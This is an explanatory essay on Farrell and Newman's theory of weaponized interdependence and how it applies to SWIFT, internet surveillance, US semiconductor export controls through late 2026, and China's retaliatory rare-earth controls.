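# Abraham Newman on weaponized interdependence and US chip export controls

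## What weaponized interdependence means

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the hubs of global economic networks to coerce or monitor others. The political scientists Abraham Newman, of Georgetown University, and Henry Farrell, now at Johns Hopkins University, introduced the idea in 2019 to explain how the United States could push Iran's banks out of the world's payment system or search foreigners' payment records in bulk. The idea has since spread to debates about technology trade, especially US export controls on advanced computer chips for China. An export control forbids selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Governments used export controls long before the theory existed, and whether a particular control counts as weaponized interdependence depends largely on whether the buyer can find another supplier.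 Much of the theory concerns the conditions under which buyers can't.

Newman received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2005 and teaches in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and its government department. His early work dealt mainly with regulation and standards, and had little to do with coercion. *Protectors of Privacy* (2008) covers rules on personal data, and *Voluntary Disruptions* (2018, with Elliot Posner) covers informal international standards in finance. He and Farrell studied disputes between the European Union and the United States over data, including one over the US Treasury's access to bank messages held in Europe, and brought that work together in *Of Privacy and Power* (2019). The dispute over bank messages then became half the evidence for the theory of weaponized interdependence. Newman has written nearly everything on the theory with Farrell, so the views below are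 both men's unless only one is named.

### The argument

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, an article in the journal International Security, Farrell and Newman (2019) start from research in sociology and statistics indicating that large, unplanned networks tend to grow lopsided. Many liberal writers on globalization expected economic networks to spread power instead, because with enough connections among enough actors, no government could dominate the rest.

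A network consists of nodes (banks, servers, firms) and the ties between them. In simple models of growth, a new node is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. Over time, that slight preference produces a few nodes with an enormous number of ties. Economic motives have the same effect. A messaging service becomes more valuable to each bank as more banks use it, and one central switchboard is cheaper to run than thousands of separate lines. The result is a hub, a firm or institution through which a large share of a network's traffic or production must pass. Hubs are hard to dislodge because a rival with a better product still has to persuade many users to move at about the same time. Farrell and Newman expect these structures to last over the short to medium term, but not forever.

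Businesses build hubs to save money or corner a market, usually without thinking about statecraft. But every hub has offices, servers and staff that fall under the authority of the local government. Because American and other Western firms led the latest wave of innovation, the hubs are concentrated in rich industrial countries, especially the United States. The 2019 article names only the European Union and, increasingly, China as other notable holders of this advantage.

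Besides having the hub on its territory, a government needs laws that let it give orders to the hub and an agency that can enforce them. The US has the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. The EU had no counterpart when Farrell and Newman wrote, and could use its hold over payment messaging only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. Because of this requirement, the theory can predict when states will hold back as well as when they will coerce others.

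Hubs can give states two forms of power. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone, is the power to gather information on others from what passes through a hub. The state needs physical access to the hub or legal authority over it, and domestic rules that allow it to collect the records. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny a rival access to a network by controlling its hub. The state must be able to order the hub to turn a customer away, and the customer must lack a good substitute. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together. A chokepoint is therefore a hub, or a step in a supply chain, that a state can close to others and that they cannot soon replace.

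If six trading firms all deal directly with one another, there are fifteen links, five to a firm. A government that cuts one link deprives a firm of one of its five partners, or perhaps none if a third firm passes the goods along. Someone listening in on that link learns about one relationship in fifteen. If all six firms instead trade through a single exchange, they need only six links, which is much cheaper for everybody. But the government with authority over the exchange can cut a firm off from all five partners with one order, and can read all fifteen relationships in one set of books. If a second exchange opens abroad, the expelled firm can move there, unless the second government joins the ban.

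### Payments and the internet

Farrell and Newman applied the theory to financial messaging and the internet. They call this a plausibility probe, a check that the theory fits some important cases, which is much weaker than a test across all networks. Both networks matter to counterterrorism and to rivalry among great powers. Both were also considered the most decentralized parts of the world economy, so finding hubs there would be strong evidence against the liberal picture. The two networks also gave Washington different kinds of control, a difference that is hard to explain by American strength alone.

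SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a proprietary system that First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing. They put the headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. The service grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries in 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

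In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could subpoena the records. SWIFT kept a copy of them in Virginia, which made it much harder to refuse. For years the Treasury secretly searched the messages for signs of terrorist financing. When the programme became public, some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved so long as the United States shared what it found.

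That was the panopticon effect. SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, after a private American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused it of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. In February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned financial messaging services to Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Ending the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

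Farrell and Newman conclude that the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled against concerted European opposition. Events in 2018 fit the second claim less well. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again. The EU resisted, but SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions anyway, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The American threat was enough without EU support, although European opposition went no further than protest.

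Internet traffic became concentrated, although the network's designers wanted it to have no centre and many early enthusiasts thought governments could never control it. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic, and one estimate that Farrell and Newman cite put 70 per cent of the world's web traffic through Northern Virginia. A few American companies came to hold the data of users almost everywhere outside China. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, exploited this concentration in what Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called "a home game for us." It compelled technology companies to produce records on foreigners under a programme called PRISM, and it copied traffic in bulk with the cooperation of carriers such as AT&T.

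Yet Washington very rarely tried to cut anyone off. Since the 1990s it had committed to letting online firms regulate themselves, so officials had few legal means of ordering those firms to exclude a country or a user. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. In 2009 a US official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during protests in Iran, and even that modest request caused controversy. The case supports the prediction of surveillance without exclusion. But it doesn't show how much of the restraint came from missing legal powers, which are part of the theory, and how much came from a belief in openness, which is a policy that another administration may drop.

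### Sanctions, market size and complex interdependence

An ordinary trade sanction closes the sanctioning country's own market to the target. Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, a later chapter on their research agenda, that newer measures close off the networks other countries use to deal with one another. Many more people therefore have to obey them. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in America. These secondary sanctions punish third parties for doing business with the target. European banks fear them because losing dollar payments would hurt a bank far more than losing its American customers.

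Bargaining power based on market size depends instead on how badly others want to sell to a country's consumers, and economists can measure it roughly by population or national income. A big domestic market wouldn't have let the Treasury see a payment between two foreign banks. Farrell and Newman also argue that closing American and European markets alone would have hurt Iran much less, since it could have found other financial partners.

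An older idea is bilateral dependence, in which one country needs a good from another and has no ready substitute. Drezner (2020) argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a country can leave a lopsided relationship with one other country more easily than a system that everybody uses. Export controls can exploit either kind of dependence. A ban on selling grain is bilateral pressure, which is weak if other countries have grain to sell. A ban on selling a component exploits a chokepoint if only one country supplies it and manufacturers in many countries need it.

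Farrell and Newman argue mainly against complex interdependence, the account of world politics that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye set out in *Power and Interdependence*. Keohane and Nye described a world of many kinds of actors, with no fixed ranking of issues and little use for military force. They took account of power, acknowledging that a country without substitute suppliers is vulnerable and that the United States looked roughly like a hub. But they expected several hubs, and expected the inequalities to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. Farrell and Newman argue that the most important networks have moved in the opposite direction. Newman discussed weaponized interdependence with Elizabeth Rosenberg in October 2019 on the first episode of the journal's podcast, *Off the Page*. CNAS's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), a Washington think tank's notice of the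 conversation, contrasts the idea with the belief that interdependence brings cooperation.

Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, thinks that attributing this belief to the liberals caricatures them. Keohane's *After Hegemony* defined cooperation as a process in which states adjust to one another through discord, so coercion short of war might just be the kind of rough bargaining he had already allowed for. This is a good point about Keohane, but it doesn't settle the factual dispute over whether the inequalities in these networks shrink with time.

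Others had noticed that networks could be used as weapons before Farrell and Newman did. Norrlof (2025) lists several forerunners, among them Juan Zarate, a former US official whose *Treasury's War* (2013) described the use of financial networks against terrorists, and Cameron Rotblat, who wrote of "weaponizing the plumbing" of finance. The 2019 article added a general mechanism that covers both payments and the internet, along with conditions under which it should fail.

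### Objections and replies

In March 2021 Farrell, Newman and Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, published *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume in which other scholars tested the idea. Michael Mastanduno's chapter, "Hegemony and Fear", looks to national security to explain when the United States is likely to use this power. The original theory has trouble explaining the timing. The United States was central to capital markets long before it made heavy use of financial sanctions, and Treasury officials at first resisted such measures as counterproductive. If the structure stayed the same while the behaviour changed, the structure can't be the whole explanation. Drezner summarises Mastanduno as saying that opportunity and willingness don't always coincide.

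Drezner's introduction uses the gap to help explain why countries joined these networks. They may have done so precisely because the state at the centre hadn't yet grasped what it could do with them, and because private firms had built them. By contrast, a pipeline network run by Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, makes customers wary from the start. Farrell and Newman later gave their own account of governments' willingness to use such networks as weapons in their book *Underground Empire* (2023). In a passage that Drezner quotes in *America's Underground Grand Strategy*, they describe agencies that built tools for use against Al-Qaeda or North Korea and then kept finding new uses, each a possible precedent for the next. This explains gradual expansion better than deliberate decisions, and it gives little help in predicting when a government will hold back.

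Stacie Goddard's *Embedded Revisionism* (2018) argues that the place of a revisionist state, one that wants to change the existing order, in a network of institutions shapes the resources with which it can challenge them. Applied to economic networks, this means that China and Russia are targets but can also gain leverage from their own connections. Stuster considers the gains she describes regional and limited, well short of displacing the United States. Drezner is also unimpressed by the challengers' record. He wrote in 2020 that Russian gas cutoffs had produced uneven results and that China had weakened its own position in the long term by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, cars, aircraft and electronics, and China dominates their processing. It has imposed far broader restrictions on them since Drezner wrote.

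Thomas Oatley's chapter on finance raises what may be the most damaging problem for the theory, that controlling a network does not always produce results. American control of financial networks helped against terrorist organizations and helped bring Iran to negotiate, but it achieved less against Russia, a stronger target. Bruce Jentleson similarly complains that Farrell and Newman measure power and pay too little attention to whether the target does what the coercer wants. Drezner largely accepts this criticism, which is a substantial retreat from any reading of the theory in which a state that controls a hub gets what it wants. He writes that the conditions for successful sanctions are much what they were before. Network power makes coercion easier and reduces the need for allies, so governments attempt it more often, with no guarantee that it works. When he wrote, the Trump administration's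 financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won no concessions, though its secondary sanctions did work against European allies.

The historian Harold James writes in the volume, "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse." The 2019 article had already warned that targets would isolate themselves, build alternatives or use the network against the state that controls it. It singled out Washington's European allies, which control hubs or could plausibly create them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Introducing a New Paper on ‘Weaponized Interdependence’*, urged officials to treat each act of economic coercion as a move in a larger system of actions and counter-actions. Stuster doubts that overuse is what drives states to build alternatives. He argues that rising powers would build their own networks anyway, since the mere possibility of exclusion should be reason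 enough. The evidence at the time was thin on both sides. Europe set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, but many European companies left Iran anyway.

The editors also worried about the term's popularity. Farrell and Newman complain in their research-agenda chapter that people were already using it loosely, as a label for every sort of economic pressure. Captain Nathaniel Ewing of the US Air Force, who reviewed the volume for Air University Press, found that several of its own examples stretched the term. The original article had defined it more strictly. It excluded the oil market, for example, because there are too many sellers for any single point of control.

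"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) discusses physical supply chains only briefly, in a footnote on Huawei and some remarks on ZTE, both Chinese telecommunications firms, and in a mention of unpublished research. Whether the theory applies to a supply chain therefore depends on the facts of the industry, such as who makes what, how long a replacement would take and how far one government's law reaches. Drezner's introduction gives one reason to think it applies to some supply chains, noting that technologies requiring massive fixed investment are generally less vulnerable to disruption by newcomers.

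## Semiconductors as a chokepoint

Few industries, if any, need more fixed investment than advanced chipmaking. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion and is useless without machines, software and experience that very few firms have. Although hundreds of companies in many countries contribute to a single processor, the industry is not the dispersed network that liberal writers on globalization expected. At several steps the whole industry depends on a handful of suppliers, and at one step on a single company.

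### Where the supply chain narrows

A modern AI processor contains tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to lay out by hand, so they use specialised design software. Three firms dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Many chip designers, including Nvidia, own no factories and send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

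The foundry projects the design onto a silicon wafer with light, one layer at a time. Shorter wavelengths print finer features, and the most advanced factories rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. The New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus, quoted in Farrell (2026), *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, describes how lasers in these machines hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, producing a plasma fifty times hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss collect the light, and a nanometre of tin debris would ruin them. Getting this to work even once took decades. Farrell, writing alone here, says the machines are a chokepoint because no company in another jurisdiction can currently make its own.

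TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry and makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, including Nvidia's. Besides ASML's machines, its factories need tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Many of these tools come from three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and others come from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Design software is the only one of the narrowest points that is mainly under American authority. ASML is under the Dutch government's authority and TSMC is under Taiwan's. Washington had faced a similar problem with SWIFT, which is based in Belgium. Newman told the economist Paul Krugman in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026) that governments in this position look for a legal channel into a company's operations. With chips, that channel is the American equipment and software used in foreign factories.

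### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology or software. The Commerce Department had a little-used version of the rule for decades and rewrote it in 2020 to target Huawei.

In May 2019 the department had put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. American firms could no longer freely sell chips to Huawei, but TSMC still could. For most goods going to China, US controls applied to a foreign-made product only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of its value. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed phone processors in China and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC judged that these chips fell below that threshold and kept delivering them.

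The May 2020 version of the rule dropped the question of what was in the chip and asked how the manufacturer had made it. Applied to a HiSilicon processor, it works like this:

1. HiSilicon is on the Entity List, so the processor comes from a listed company's design.
2. TSMC manufactures it with chipmaking equipment based on specified American technology. Every advanced foundry has such equipment.
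3. TSMC knows that the finished chip is going to Huawei.
4. The chip therefore falls under US export controls, though it may contain no American parts and never enter the United States. TSMC needs a licence from Washington to deliver it.

If TSMC had ignored an American order about a sale between two Asian companies, it would have risked penalties and the loss of American tools, spare parts and servicing. Without those, it could not have supplied its other customers either. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei that month and made its last deliveries in September. European banks had made a similar choice when they gave up business with Iran to keep their access to the dollar.

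Under the May rule, Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by others. In August 2020 the department extended the rule to chips made with the specified technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale.

### How Washington came to use chips as a weapon

Farrell and Newman published two accounts of this history in September 2023, their book *Underground Empire* and a Wall Street Journal essay, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*. The essay covers the controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 on advanced chips, including those used for AI. These controls used the same technique as the Huawei rule, but against a whole country. The essay quotes Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export control system from 2010 to 2017, as saying that foreign dependence on American equipment put every such chip "on the planet" under US controls.

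The word "stumbled" in the title fits the book's picture of agencies that kept finding new uses for the tools they had, and it also fits the early history of the chip controls. In 2018 the first Trump administration cut off ZTE's American supplies because the company had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after Trump relented. The administration had been enforcing sanctions on other countries, but the case also showed how much a large Chinese technology company depended on American parts. The administration next targeted Huawei, this time to keep the company's equipment out of the world's 5G networks.

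"Stumbled" describes the October 2022 export controls less well, because by then officials knew what such controls could do and had chosen a purpose for them. In September, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) points out that earlier policy had tried to deny China technology with likely military uses, and that Sullivan's formula nearly erased the line between civilian and military chips.

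Chris Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War* (2022), quotes an official who called weaponized interdependence a "beautiful thing." Farrell and Newman had meant the term partly as a warning. Farrell told Krugman that they never expected the situation to be stable unless the dominant power was extremely careful. Readers have tended to remember the part about power. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes their book's description of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web" and cites the book among scholarship that supports the American strategy. The article fairly represents how much power Farrell and Newman think the United States has, but not how safely they think it can use that power.

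### The rules in December 2026

The controls expanded after October 2022. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, added new foreign direct product rules covering chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Close allies in the top tier would have had nearly free access to advanced chips, most countries would have faced limits, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have stayed shut out.

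The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. According to Kharon, a sanctions research company, the administration objected among other things that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that the Bureau published guidance on China's own advanced chips the same day. The Bureau warned that Huawei's Ascend AI processors had probably been made in breach of the foreign direct product rule, so companies using them might also break US law.

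In the summer of 2025 the administration began to reopen sales to China, agreeing to license the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, which it had restricted only that April. On December 8 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers. The Bureau put this into effect on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, the default had been to refuse such licences. Officials would now consider each application on its merits, provided the chip was no more powerful than roughly the level of the H200.

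The conditions are elaborate. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 therefore travels from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to the United States and then back across the Pacific. It incurs a 25 per cent tariff when it enters the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sellers must also list any remote users of the chips who are in China or belong to Chinese companies. Licensing thus gives Washington some of the panopticon effect, although chips themselves do not transmit information about their owners as payment messages do.

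The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on November 19, 2026. It addresses how Chinese companies can get around the controls without smuggling, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling would reach it, a tiny number for an AI data centre. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos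 are exempt.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement. The rule narrows the ways foundries can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still applies worldwide.

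As of December 2026, China still can't buy the strongest American AI chips, or chips of that class made in foreign factories with the specified American technology. Chinese customers can apparently still apply for H200s, since neither the Bureau's summary nor the law firm's list of changes mentions withdrawing the January policy. Washington has loosened controls on one class of chip while extending its authority over data centres in third countries. According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so the department that once searched SWIFT's records now also drafts chip controls.

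### A supply chain is not a payment network

"The Illusion of Controls" uses semiconductors to argue that countries cannot easily weaponize interdependence, especially in supply chains. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, mostly because chips differ from bank messages.

SWIFT can disconnect a bank from its partners in one step, whereas whoever buys a chip can resell it, hide it or rent it out. TSMC's refusal stopped Huawei from ordering its own processors there, but keeping Nvidia's chips from every Chinese user requires supervising distributors, data centres and shell companies in dozens of countries. Much of the November rule deals with this supervision.

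Allied governments also have their own authority over exports. ASML does not sell EUV machines to China because the United States pressed European governments to forbid it, and a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the ban to older machines. Asked about the company's status as a chokepoint, an ASML vice-president told Lewis-Kraus, "I don't want to be choked." The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act without its allies' consent, but using it against them has political consequences.

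A country can't replace SWIFT just by spending money, because a new payment network is almost worthless until thousands of banks join it. A chip, by contrast, is useful to its buyer even if nobody else has one. Nvidia's programming software does tie customers to its products, but a government willing to pay can support an inferior domestic chip for years and order its companies to use it. The obstacle to replacing foreign chips is engineering rather than coordination. EUV lithography shows how large that obstacle can be, but money and time solve engineering problems more reliably than they change the habits of 11,000 banks.

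Farrell and Newman can reasonably answer part of this objection. Their theory requires only some centralization and a great power that can put pressure on whoever runs the chokepoints, not a single hub. ASML and TSMC meet the first requirement. Huawei's loss of its supplier in 2020 is strong evidence for the second, since a foreign company gave up a major customer on American orders. Huawei's experience refutes the claim that a supply chain can't be a chokepoint at all, but it doesn't answer the better objection, which is about how long a chokepoint lasts.

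*Hard Then, Harder Now* makes that case with the history of Cold War export controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. The list of banned goods kept growing because nearly every advanced technology had some military use and because American politicians competed to look tough. Allies resented the growing restrictions, and some firms violated them. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

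The article credits CoCom with some effect, citing a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But it attributes the Soviet lag largely to a planned economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese firms can make good use of such technology. China also trades heavily with the allies whose help Washington needs, and most of them find it less threatening than they found the Soviet Union.

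The five countries and the data centres that the November rule added fit the comparison very well. The reopening of H200 sales fits it less well, because it shows that the list can also shrink, at least when the exporter lobbies effectively. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had pressed for the change for months.

The article presents these findings as a problem for weaponized interdependence, but Farrell and Newman can accept nearly all of them, since the findings match the warnings in their 2019 article. If they do, the theory is consistent with both a chokepoint that holds and one that erodes. Evidence about chips then can't count against it without a rough estimate of how fast erosion should happen, which the theory doesn't provide. That rate is most of what matters for policy. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes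 that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, which Farrell and Newman would hardly dispute.

### Whether the chokepoint still holds

Huawei recovered from the 2020 export controls. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made without EUV machines, and it has since built a business in AI chips. But making a few million phone processors is easier than supplying the computing power for a country's AI industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment, with severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips. Farrell thinks the ban on EUV machines is why China has trouble catching up with the United States on AI.

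Chinese chips can weaken the chokepoint without matching Nvidia's. Training a new model usually takes many chips working together, but a company can run a finished model for its users by spreading their requests over many less powerful machines. A company that can serve its customers without Nvidia has less to lose from an export ban.

The oddest evidence is that China's own government has held back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). It put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, and judged that the H200s had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips were already cornering the Chinese market. By November several big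 internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared them. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter.

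Chinese companies evidently still want American chips, since 600,000 were sent to Hong Kong. Beijing is holding the chips back to reduce its dependence on American technology, and is accepting slower progress in AI for now. Chinese companies that keep their H200s abroad now depend on data centres that may need an American licence to serve them.

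## How China turned the same methods on the United States

Beijing's reluctance to let American chips in is one of the reactions Farrell and Newman predicted. They expected the targets of weaponized networks to disconnect, hide or retaliate. A target disconnects by ending its dependence on a hub, usually after building a substitute. It hides by moving its business to channels that the controlling state can't see or command. It retaliates by finding a hub of its own and using it against the state that first targeted it.

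Farrell and Newman set this out at the end of their 2019 article, citing a paper they had presented the previous September. One of their examples, Russia's reported interest in payments over a blockchain, amounts to hiding, because a blockchain is a shared ledger with no central operator that Washington could give orders to. They thought such reactions would multiply as the dominant state used its hubs more. But they wrote only that targets "may" respond in these ways, and they disclaimed "precise predictions" about a rival's strategy. Almost any response would fit a forecast this broad. Their claim that a rival's own institutions and its position in the network would shape its response is more informative.

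There were already signs of disconnection when the article appeared. It noted that the American ban on ZTE in 2018 had apparently made China rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The idea of retaliation was bolder, because China had few means to retaliate in 2019. Medeiros and Polk (2025), in *China's New Economic Weapons*, write that when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List that May, Chinese officials had "no legal mechanisms for equivalent retaliation" against American companies.

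### How China built the means

Farrell and Newman's 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, "The Weaponized World Economy", traces China's alarm to 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. Chinese officials learned from the disclosures how much American technology companies could do for American intelligence, and they later learned about chokepoints from the ZTE and Huawei cases. China responded by building an export control system that closely resembles the American one.

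China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, brought scattered regulations into one framework. It also allows "reciprocal measures" against countries that abuse export controls in ways that harm China. In October 2024, China issued regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and within a month it published a single list of roughly 700 controlled items. By then it had also banned the export of equipment and technology for processing rare earths.

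China had dominated rare-earth processing for years, so it already had the hub that the 2019 theory requires. Between 2019 and 2024, it added the legal means to use it.

China's first imitation of the American system gave it legal power without a chokepoint. Two weeks after the Huawei listing, the Ministry of Commerce announced an Unreliable Entity List, its counterpart to the US Entity List, but it put no one on the list until February 2023. Medeiros, a colleague of Newman's at Georgetown, and Polk, who runs a China research firm, counted 38 designations by March 2025, of which 95 per cent were American firms involved in arms sales to Taiwan. Most of those firms do little or no business in China, so the penalties had little effect on them.

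### Why processing and licences matter more than ore

China produces 60 per cent of the world's rare earths but processes nearly 90 per cent, according to *What China's Ban on Rare Earths Processing Technology Exports Means*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The difference is ore mined in other countries and sent to China. Rare earths occur together and are chemically very similar, so separating them takes long sequences of chemical steps. Few companies outside China have mastered these steps, so a country that opens a mine without a separation plant still depends on China.

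For this reason Farrell and Newman attribute China's power to its processing technology and its licensing system. The technology ban protects the first. The International Energy Agency's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited from Export and Restricted for Export* (2024) summarises the December 2023 version of the ban as covering technology for rare earth mining, mineral processing and smelting, and for making the chemicals that extract rare earths. The ban makes it harder for the United States to build a substitute, roughly as the embargo on EUV machines does for China.

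Licensing lets Beijing choose its targets, because officials can approve sales to one factory and refuse them to another. An embargo on ore would hit every buyer, including countries that China wants to keep as friends.

The licensing system also collects information. The first draft of China's export control law required an exporter to submit a technical description of the item, a statement of who would use it and for what, and a copy of the contract, according to *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017), a summary by the law firm Covington. If a German company orders magnets containing dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat, officials in Beijing learn from the application what kind of motor the magnets are for. After thousands of applications, they can work out which foreign factories would stop without Chinese material and how soon. The office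 that can close the chokepoint therefore also gains a panopticon effect.

In an October 2025 essay written without Newman, Farrell points out that the United States had done something similar. In 2021 the Biden administration asked TSMC and other chip companies to share data on inventories and demand "voluntarily", while threatening to compel them if they refused. The data would have revealed a lot about their customers' businesses.

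### From gallium to the truces

China announced its first controls of this kind on chip materials in July 2023, requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised semiconductors and optical equipment. Controls on graphite and antimony followed. Medeiros and Polk describe these early measures as largely ad hoc, short-notice reactions to moves by the United States and its allies. The measures still had an effect, with Chinese customs data showing no direct shipments of gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024.

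On December 3, 2024, a day after the Commerce Department issued its new rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned the sale of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Direct shipments of two of these had already stopped, so the more important change was that the ban also covered Chinese minerals passing through third countries. Medeiros and Polk identify this third-country rule as Beijing's first use of the authority over foreign transactions that its 2020 law gave it.

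China imposed its most damaging controls on April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. It began requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. By May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had shut a Chicago car factory for a week because of a parts shortage.

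The United States responded late that month by restricting sales of chip design software to China. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up its rare-earth licences and the United States would lift some of its newest controls. In early July American officials told the software companies that they could sell to China again. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, later said that permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip was part of the same deal. China's magnet exports more than doubled between May and June, but were still more than a third lower than in June 2024.

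Washington had imposed and lifted its software export restrictions within about six weeks. Farrell and Newman begin their Foreign Affairs essay with the June deal because they see it as the moment when other countries started doing to the United States what it had done to them. The deal gave Beijing relief from recent restrictions but left the core of the October 2022 controls in place.

At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 China announced its broadest rare-earth rules so far. They added five elements and reached goods made outside China, using two tests:

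- A foreign product needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, far below the American threshold of a quarter.
- Rare-earth materials and magnets made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology needed a licence too, whatever they contained. This is the logic of the foreign direct product rule.

Foreign weapons manufacturers would get no licences. Farrell thought Beijing was unlikely to withdraw the rules, and that the bureaucracy behind them would survive even if it did. But within a month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

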